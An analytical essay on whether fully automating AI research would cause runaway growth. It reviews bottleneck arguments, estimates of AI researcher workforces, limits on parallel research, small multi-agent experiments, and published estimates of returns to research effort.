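Continued automation can offset Baumol's cost disease by moving tasks out of the slow-improving part of the economy. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet the economy settles into steady growth and the automated share of income stays at around a third, because new automation raises that share while falling prices lower it.

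Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much US growth has relied on automating new tasks. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several sectors and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, American business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Automation was therefore the source of most of the growth, but a constant supply of newly automated tasks was needed just to keep growth at its ordinary pace. The estimate is fragile, because if businesses automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the method can no longer establish that machines improved much faster than people.

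They also calculate limited gains from future automation. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, if nothing else changed. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share cognitive workers account for, would raise output by 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. If 5% of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity in the other 95% would make output about 3.6 times larger. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

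Coey (2025) argues in an essay on cost disease that part of the economy can change enormously while overall growth stays slow. Software, for example, could become almost free without visibly raising a country's growth rate. Baumol's argument bears on how much the rest of the economy would gain from a runaway process inside AI research, but it does not rule out such a process.

### Automating the search for ideas

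The same reasoning applies when machines help to produce ideas as well as goods. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a single wave of research automation leaves the economy with more technology than it would otherwise have had, but long-run growth returns to its old rate, provided that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which makes growth permanently higher but not runaway.

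The model produces infinite output in finite time only if machines do every research task and existing ideas, on balance, help researchers find new ones.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the approach to full automation. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In both cases automation speeds up the search for ideas, which speeds up automation, but growth explodes only when no tasks need people.

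*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. The two groups also disagree about how fast automation will come. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than they allow and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. A bottleneck that lasts five years has very different consequences from one that lasts fifty, and most bottlenecks in the historical record were long.

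### Gains that spread to other sectors

Most of the benefits of past inventions also went outside the research that produced them. The spinning mule made yarn cheaper, but cheap yarn is little help in inventing a better mule. Chip makers could use their own chips in their research, but most of the chips went into other people's phones, games and office computers. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that companies also fail to capture most of the economic benefit of their own research, which gives them less reason to do more of it.

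Fully automated AI research would keep more of its gains, because its product is itself a researcher.

Progress in one sector can also speed up later progress in that sector indirectly, through its effects on the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Better software might help engineers design better chips, for example, which would then speed up software research. The model also has a second feedback loop, in which research makes the economy richer and a richer economy can pay for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

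The two loops can speed up progress together even if neither is strong enough to do so alone. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that after each 10% improvement in technology, the next takes 10% more research effort to arrive equally fast. If better tools add the equivalent of 7% more effort and extra income pays for another 4%, the total is 11% and progress speeds up. Either loop alone would add less than the required 10%, so progress would slow down.

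Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, technology and output become infinite within six years when software research is fully automated, even though only 5% of tasks in other sectors are.

Software research probably drives most of that result. Under the bottleneck formula, a sector with 5% of its research automated could speed up by only about 5%, however good the AI. Even at an elasticity of one, AI that was 1,000 times more productive would make research there just 1.4 times faster. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to get there. Its calibration uses trends from years when companies were also adding staff and chips quickly. According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. The result depends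 heavily on that condition, and Jones and Tonetti expect the last tasks to be automated slowly.

Epoch AI doubts that AI would speed up growth mainly through research. By its estimate, formal research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. This accounting may undervalue research, because companies would have less reason to keep buying machines if nobody improved them. Epoch AI's stronger argument is that research involves more than abstract reasoning. It judged that only six of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks need abstract reasoning alone, while others involve handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. AI could therefore fully automate AI research and still leave people with much of the work in medicine.

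The effect on the economy would then depend on whether AI can also do ordinary work. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automating research alone might not. Benjamin Jones describes the obstacle as a double bottleneck, in which the slowest tasks hold back each field of research and the slowest fields hold back the economy.

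### Whether the human tasks ever run out

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Aghion and colleagues discuss, suggest that people may invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones, which would keep both the automated share and the growth rate constant. Particle physics seems to fit this pattern. Computers vastly improved some key tasks, but the economist Bronwyn Hall, in comments that Benjamin Jones cites, notes that people still perform a high share of the important ones. AI that writes code has likewise given engineers more code to review. If every automated project created new human work equal to 1% of the original work, research could never go more than 100 times faster.

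Jones and Tonetti treat most tasks that seem new as new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, an extra essential task can easily reduce output because it adds another possible bottleneck. A laboratory would have no reason to adopt a method that created work for people unless it saved more time elsewhere.

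People can also drop or redesign a task that machines cannot do. Tractors made horseshoes unnecessary on most farms, so nobody had to build a machine to shoe horses. A laboratory whose AI is poor at choosing between ideas could have it test fifty of them instead of waiting for a person to pick the best. The incentive to do this grows as the AI gets faster. If 99% of the work is automated and AI is 1,000 times faster than people, removing the last human step makes research eleven times faster. The laboratory would benefit even if each result were worth half as much.

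Some steps are harder to remove. Running fifty tests takes more chips than running one. If only people can tell whether the AI's results are correct, a laboratory that skips human review saves time but lets errors through, and later projects may build on those errors. A law that requires human approval also stays in force no matter how much it slows the work.

The history of new tasks is a limited guide to full automation. New work went to people because each machine could do only a narrow range of jobs, and only people were flexible enough to take on the rest. AI that could do every task in the field would be able to learn most new ones too. The objection from new tasks is therefore stronger against predictions that full automation is close than against predictions of what would follow it. A laboratory can also gain a great deal without automating every task, since cutting the human share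 of the work from 1% to 0.1% raises its maximum speed-up from 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

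## A research workforce that can be copied

Fully automating AI research also changes how the field gets more researchers. A laboratory has to wait decades for a new human researcher to grow up and train, and it loses that person's skills when they leave. An AI researcher is a program, so a company can start another copy whenever it has free chips. The copy begins with everything the original learned in training, and it can also begin with the notes and code from the original's current project. Denain and Rivière write in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that companies can copy and deploy software almost instantly, while factory workers have to build each robot from parts.

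Upgrades spread just as quickly, because a company that trains a better model can switch its whole AI workforce to it within days. If universities found a much better way to teach machine learning, the average human researcher would improve over decades, as new graduates replaced older staff.

Copying the program costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run. The size of the workforce therefore depends on how many chips a company has for running models and how much computation each worker needs. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the potential workforce doubles every five and a half months, and the computing power behind it doubles every nine.

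### Counting the workers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. They count in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model generates:

tokens generated per day / tokens per researcher-day = 10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

The estimate is 20 million researcher-equivalents, each doing as much in a day as a human researcher. The range is 2 million to 200 million, because a researcher-day might take ten times more or fewer tokens than assumed. The range doesn't account for any other errors.

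OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day is probably the most reliable number in the calculation. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), whose method Chan and colleagues follow, reached a similar figure in two ways. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100-equivalent chips for running models, enough to generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was also sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, and adding the use of OpenAI's models by other software, that comes to around 20 trillion tokens a day.

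However, most of those tokens go to customers, so the company would have to shut down its products to put all of them into research. That sacrifice is getting larger, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). With a tenth of this capacity for research, the company would have 2 million workers on the central estimate.

The number of tokens in a researcher-day is much shakier. Chan and colleagues take it from a set of AI research tasks on which models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. But eight hours of running isn't necessarily a day's worth of human research, because a model can use up its tokens on poor work. Other ways of converting computation into workers give very different totals for the same company:

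| Basis of the conversion | One worker-day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Output of models in research runs of up to 8 hours | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks timed with people | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | About 100,000 |

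Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and software-task methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The software-task method is the better guide because it measures the resources a model uses to complete a known piece of human work. The estimate from the brain comparison is far below the range given by Chan and colleagues, but nobody knows how many operations a brain performs.

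A newer estimate also points to the lower part of that range. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to estimate how many agents the world's new chips could run. The computing power produced worldwide over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. OpenAI's 480,000 chips were only about 3% of the world's stock in early 2026, so if they could run 20 million workers, the world's chips could already have run more than 600 million. Even if each agent works around the clock and so counts as three people, that total is hard to reconcile with Li and Bye's figures for a much larger stock.

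Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. The first such system might need far more computation per task, but the definition of full automation limits how far off this assumption can be. Epoch AI put the cost of an hour of debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for an engineer. A system that cost a hundred times as much as GPT-5 would cost more than the engineer, so it would not count as full automation.

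A high initial cost would also fall. The price of reaching a given level of AI performance has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware has improved. At those rates, the price falls 100-fold in roughly eight months to two years, which is the basis for Chan and colleagues' estimate that the workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years.

These errors multiply together. If the total is 2 million workers, the bottom of the range, and research gets a tenth of the capacity, 200,000 workers are left, still about 20 times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted at the leading laboratories in 2025. If each worker also needed 20 times as much compute to run as today's models, the AI workforce would be no larger than the human one. All three assumptions are needed to cancel the increase, so a large increase is likely, but the figure of 20 million is little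 more than a placeholder.

### More, faster and better workers

Twenty million researchers at human speed and 400,000 researchers at fifty times human speed do the same amount of work in a day. The smaller group would probably make more progress. A fast worker can finish one step and use the result in the next, while a large group has to divide the problem into parts that don't depend on each other.

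Economists usually use an exponent to describe the penalty for dividing work among more people. If the number of workers rises n-fold, research speeds up by a factor of n raised to that exponent. An exponent of one means no penalty. The last column of the table shows an increase from 4,000 researchers to 20 million.

| Exponent | Speed-up from 50 times as many workers | Speed-up from 5,000 times as many |
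|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 390 |
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 |

Running the workers faster avoids this penalty. A researcher at fifty times human speed gets through a year's thinking in about a week. But only the thinking speeds up, so by Amdahl's law the time spent waiting for training runs still limits how much faster the whole project can go.

Making workers better is also different from adding more of them. Standard growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because adding students doesn't help if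 none of them would have had the idea.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, and improving it works like population growth among AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Progress depends on the slower of the two, because the remaining human tasks limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks if only capability improves. In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%.

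So the number of AI workers may be a tighter limit than the range of tasks they can do, despite the millions estimated above. But while that range stops growing once AI can do every task, workers can keep improving at the tasks they do. Chan and colleagues note that if even a vast number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, improvements in quality are worth more than any headcount suggests.

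### The slow corporations

Nobody has observed a research laboratory with millions of workers, so some forecasters have tried to reason backwards from a smaller one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power, 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but very different amounts of labour.

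| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work at fifty times human speed. Each researcher does fifty years of work in one calendar year, so for each year of work, the company's 10 million chips supply only as much computing as 200,000 chips would in a calendar year.

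Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved, which would make NormalCorp at least ten times as fast. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies time by the same factor of fifty, adds proportionally more staff and raises their quality. It should therefore also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster has to explain why today's companies happen to be at exactly the point where extra labour stops helping much.

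A 20-fold speed-up is modest given that AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much working time as NormalCorp, as well as better staff. Its workers also use more compute than those in the earlier estimate. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that a researcher working at normal speed needs a fifth of an H100, so OpenAI's 480,000 chips would support about 2.4 million researchers.

They concede several ways in which the two steps might differ:

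- Dividing work gets harder as staff numbers grow. This is why SlowCorp has only five times fewer people than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times more. The choice amounts to an exponent of 0.7 for the small step and 0.3 for the large one, and makes each worth a factor of about three.
- People lose time starting up and switching between tasks, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Readers can give SlowCorp two weeks to compensate.
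- The best researchers matter more than the typical ones. SlowCorp loses its best people, but AutomatedCorp mostly gains by raising everyone else.
- Companies already balance spending on staff and chips, and moving away from a balance can hurt more in one direction than the other. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the wheat farm is a good comparison, because research computing grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and researchers kept making use of it. One reply in the discussion of *Slow corporations* is that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models did not grow along with computing, and that this number may be what limits progress.

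A more damaging reply is that SlowCorp would struggle partly because nobody had prepared for its situation. Today's methods developed around today's ratio of people to chips, but SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher and can't finish an ordinary large training run, which takes longer than its one week. A company that had always worked under those limits would have automated far more of its testing and designed its training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter could not say by how much. This objection undermines the factor of ten, on which the rest of the argument depends. It is much weaker against AutomatedCorp, whose workers have fifty years to adapt.

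Another commenter expects large research groups to repeat each other's work. A thousand researchers might find "the same 20 insights 50 times", so the commenter thought a 10-fold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt answers that even if output grows only with the number of workers to the power of 0.4, about the harshest penalty he has heard of, fifty times as many workers would still multiply output by about five, and the workers are also fifty times faster. His answer assumes that the extra speed is useful. A third commenter suspects that thinking longer about an experiment's design soon stops improving it, which would waste much of that speed.

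The thought experiment is better at exposing inconsistent intuitions than at producing a number. It also requires readers to ignore a limit that an actual automated laboratory would face: some computations can't be split across more chips, however fast the researchers think.

### How far research can be divided

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because two teams might discover the same algorithm. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual models of an intelligence explosion handle this badly. They allow each extra researcher to add less than the one before, but they also imply that with enough researchers, progress can be arbitrarily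 fast.

Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory where engineers are trying to lower the cost of production. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process several times. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but until somebody builds one, additional engineers have nothing useful to do.

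At any moment, then, a field has a ceiling on how much research effort it can use. Trammell calls whatever raises this ceiling "parallelization technology", and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort the ceiling allows. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but automation could reverse that.

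Suppose a laboratory has 1 million AI workers and could use 4 million. Its workforce quadruples each year, while the number of workers it can use doubles. After two years, both numbers reach 16 million. From then on, research effort only doubles each year, because the laboratory has more workers than it can use. A year later, it has 64 million workers and can use 32 million, so half of them contribute nothing.

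This limit affects AI research in two ways. First, some steps in an experiment must happen in order, because each stage of a training run starts from the result of the previous one. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but finishing any one experiment sooner requires faster chips or better methods. Second, researchers can't try every possibility at once. Even if each parameter could only be on or off, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

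The thinking also needs coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Working out how to organise them is itself a research problem, and only so many people or programs can usefully work on it.

Growth after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with research effort, the standard models' predictions hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, Trammell's model still produces an explosion, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

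This weakens the most common argument for an explosion, which is that AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Slower improvement would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model, as it does in the standard models. But faster improvement is no longer enough to show that an explosion would occur, because past data contain little information about a ceiling that research rarely reached.

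Economists fitted the growth models to research workforces that grew by a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues accept that the models may not hold for far larger amounts of labour. At its historical pace, research effort on computer chips would take more than 120 years to grow 5,000-fold. Over such a period, companies can found new laboratories, split subjects into specialities and find better ways to share results, and the measured return to extra researchers includes the benefit of these changes. A laboratory whose workforce grew 5,000-fold in a year would miss most of that benefit unless its AI workers could reorganise themselves just as fast.

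### What small teams of agents have shown

Trammell proposes testing this directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. Starting every group from the same point would separate the inefficiency of dividing the work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they can raise the limit on what adding agents achieves.

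Several experiments from 2026 approximate a copied workforce on a small scale. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. On the task most like AI research, improving the training of a small language model, they did no better than one. Progress slowed even where the extra agents helped. On a programming-contest problem, the four agents scored 21% higher than one but improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate did not prevent such plateaus.

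Larger groups have done better on work that is easier to split. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, an existing document converter. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, a group of 128 reached 51%, and a group of 1,024 reached 55%. Each doubling of the group added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 after that. Rebuilding a known program is also an easy case, because the agents can see the parts in advance.

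How the agents organise themselves matters at least as much as their number. The teams in *AutoScientists* (2026) divided their work among a model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training. They needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. Starting from an already well-tuned program, the teams found seven improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments because it kept adjusting settings that were close to their best values. This suggests that better organisation can improve the best result agents reach, at least in small groups, but these tests provide little evidence about a workforce of millions.

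### Coordination and shared blind spots

AI researchers have advantages over humans as colleagues. New copies can start with the same knowledge and view of the project, so nobody has to train or brief them. They can read each other's code and experiment logs directly. Trammell adds that they presumably won't leave to found a competitor, as human researchers often do, taking knowledge with them. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together, though a fast-growing workforce might still reach the new limit later.

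The same uniformity leads the copies to make similar mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Adding copies of a model doesn't help if they all overlook the same idea, and copies that review each other's work will tend to miss the same errors.

A standard result in statistics gives a sense of the size of the problem. If n workers each judge how promising an idea is, and any two workers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their judgements is as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

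n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.1, ten workers are worth about five independent judges, and a million are worth ten. The formula applies to judging ideas, not to carrying them out, since identical workers can take different tasks. But choosing what to try is the part of AI research where people have kept their advantage longest.

*Athanor* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that turned a raw language model into a general-purpose assistant about as good as the version released by the model's own developer. The agents worked without human help, over 500 computing jobs. They mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. They checked the format of their training data but rarely checked whether it was correct. Human teams have these habits too, but a company can reduce them by hiring people from different backgrounds.

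Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem. Trammell expects companies to solve it eventually, since they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain, and could end up with AI teams more varied than human ones. But workers trained differently don't share the same knowledge and habits, so they are harder to coordinate, and companies must train each new kind of worker before copying it.

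## Whether AI improves faster than research gets harder

If a laboratory replaced its staff with a hundred times as many AI workers, its progress would speed up at once. It would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI added enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Economists have a standard model for comparing these two effects, and several groups have fitted it to data on chess programs, image recognition and language models.

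### The growth model

In the semi-endogenous growth model, technology comes from research, but its long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the level of technology. For AI software it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when the same result takes half the computing power.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- E is the research effort at that moment.
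- λ (lambda) is the exponent that sets the penalty for dividing research among more workers. At λ = 0.5, twice the effort makes research only 1.4 times as fast.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed staff could keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster their progress slows.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

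growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Each doubling of effort multiplies technology's growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of technology divides that rate by 2^β. If effort stays constant, growth keeps slowing, and at β = 1 each doubling of technology takes twice as long as the last.

The same thing happens after a one-off increase in effort. Suppose efficiency doubles every six months, and a laboratory's research effort rises 100-fold and then stays fixed. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, progress is ten times faster at first. After about eight months, efficiency has risen tenfold and progress has slowed to its original pace. The laboratory has done 20 months' work in eight, but its progress keeps slowing after that.

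Human research has usually avoided this slowdown because the number of researchers kept growing. If effort grows by a constant percentage each year, technology settles into steady growth too. When technology runs ahead, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows. When it falls behind, the growing workforce speeds it up again. The two balance when:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

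The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses cumulative effort because technology builds on all the work done so far, so doubling the staff overnight does not immediately double the technology.

Research productivity can fall even when r is high. Transistor counts doubled every two years while research effort on chips doubled about every ten, so r was about 5. Chip progress still didn't accelerate, because people did the research and their number grew slowly no matter how good the chips became.

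Full automation removes that restraint. On a fixed stock of chips, AI workers that run twice as efficiently can be twice as numerous, so E is proportional to A. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = (kA)^λ / A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent λ − β is positive, and growth speeds up as A rises. This is equivalent to r being above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. The size of the initial workforce affects only k, which changes the speed of research at every stage but not whether it accelerates.

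### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues work through the case of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. When efficiency doubles, the extra difficulty roughly halves the growth rate, but the doubled workforce multiplies it by 2.64, so growth speeds up by 31% and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

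With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Nine doublings, which multiply efficiency by 512, take about 75 months instead of 17.

| Doubling | r = 1.39: length | r = 1.39: total so far | r = 0.8: length | r = 0.8: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
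| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

The two cases separate slowly at first. After a year, efficiency has risen about 13-fold in the first case and fivefold in the second, compared with sixfold under steady growth. A year of data from an automated laboratory might not be enough to show that its progress was slowing.

The 17-month figure is also close to the point where the model stops making sense, because the doublings in the first case get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that real progress could not follow the model that far.

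The value of λ is doubtful too. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of research, as if they never duplicated any work. The data give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a λ of around 0.4 for human work on a chess engine. With that λ and the same r of 1.39, progress would take about four and a half years to become ten times faster.

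### Published estimates of r

Most estimates use a method from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The simplest version divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. More complex versions fit the growth equation to the data year by year and allow for random drift and sudden jumps.

The data were unusually good for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024. Its efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a new version needs to play as well as an old one, jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. The estimate of r for chess is 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also report estimates from this work of about 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for automated problem solvers.

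Erdil and colleagues warn that data on research effort often explain progress no better than assuming effort has no effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls their evidence inconclusive but advises preparing for the possibility that r is high enough for runaway growth.

In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. The efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. For translation it doubled every four to six months, and for language models about every eight months. They estimated that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for limited experiment compute. In a related 2025 analysis, Davidson and Tom Houlden started from computer vision and estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

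Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. For efficiency, they had only each field's average growth rate, so they assumed steady progress and combined the data with loose prior assumptions about the parameters. All three central estimates are above 1, but only the 90% interval for language models excludes values below 1.

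Ho and Whitfill also estimated effort more directly, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, implies that effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96.

Tadepalli compares growth in the efficiency of running models with growth in staff at leading laboratories and gets a ratio of 1.07. Counting computing power as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower the ratio to about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 because, in their figures, efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year.

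| Source | Field or data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Forethought | Several AI fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, limited experiment compute | Several AI fields | None given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
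| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI staff and computing power | About 0.96 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Running efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | None given |

Several of these ten estimates share authors and rely on the same few measurements of efficiency, so an error in one measurement would shift many of them together.

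### How fast efficiency is growing

Estimates of efficiency growth vary far more than estimates of how fast laboratories add staff. In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from 2012 to 2023 data that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell threefold a year. Their data leave out post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant or teach it to reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year with post-training included,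 with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the price of running openly released models at a fixed level of performance has fallen, then divides out the part due to cheaper hardware. According to Tadepalli, the remaining decline is about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions.

The table shows how much the choice matters. Its last column divides each estimate, in logarithms, by the 3.2-fold growth in effort at OpenAI.

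| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, corrected for scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.2-fold | 10 months | 0.7 |
| Training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 8 months | 0.96 |
| Running models, science questions | 3.2-fold | 7 months | 1.0 |
| Training, *Rosetta Stone* | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.6 |
| Training and post-training, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.0 |
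| Catch-up progress, low estimate | 16-fold | 3 months | 2.4 |
| Catch-up progress, high estimate | 60-fold | 2 months | 3.6 |

The catch-up figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025. The paper fits a line over time to the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far. With so few models, such lines can be extremely steep. Ho notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply progress of more than 200-million-fold a year.

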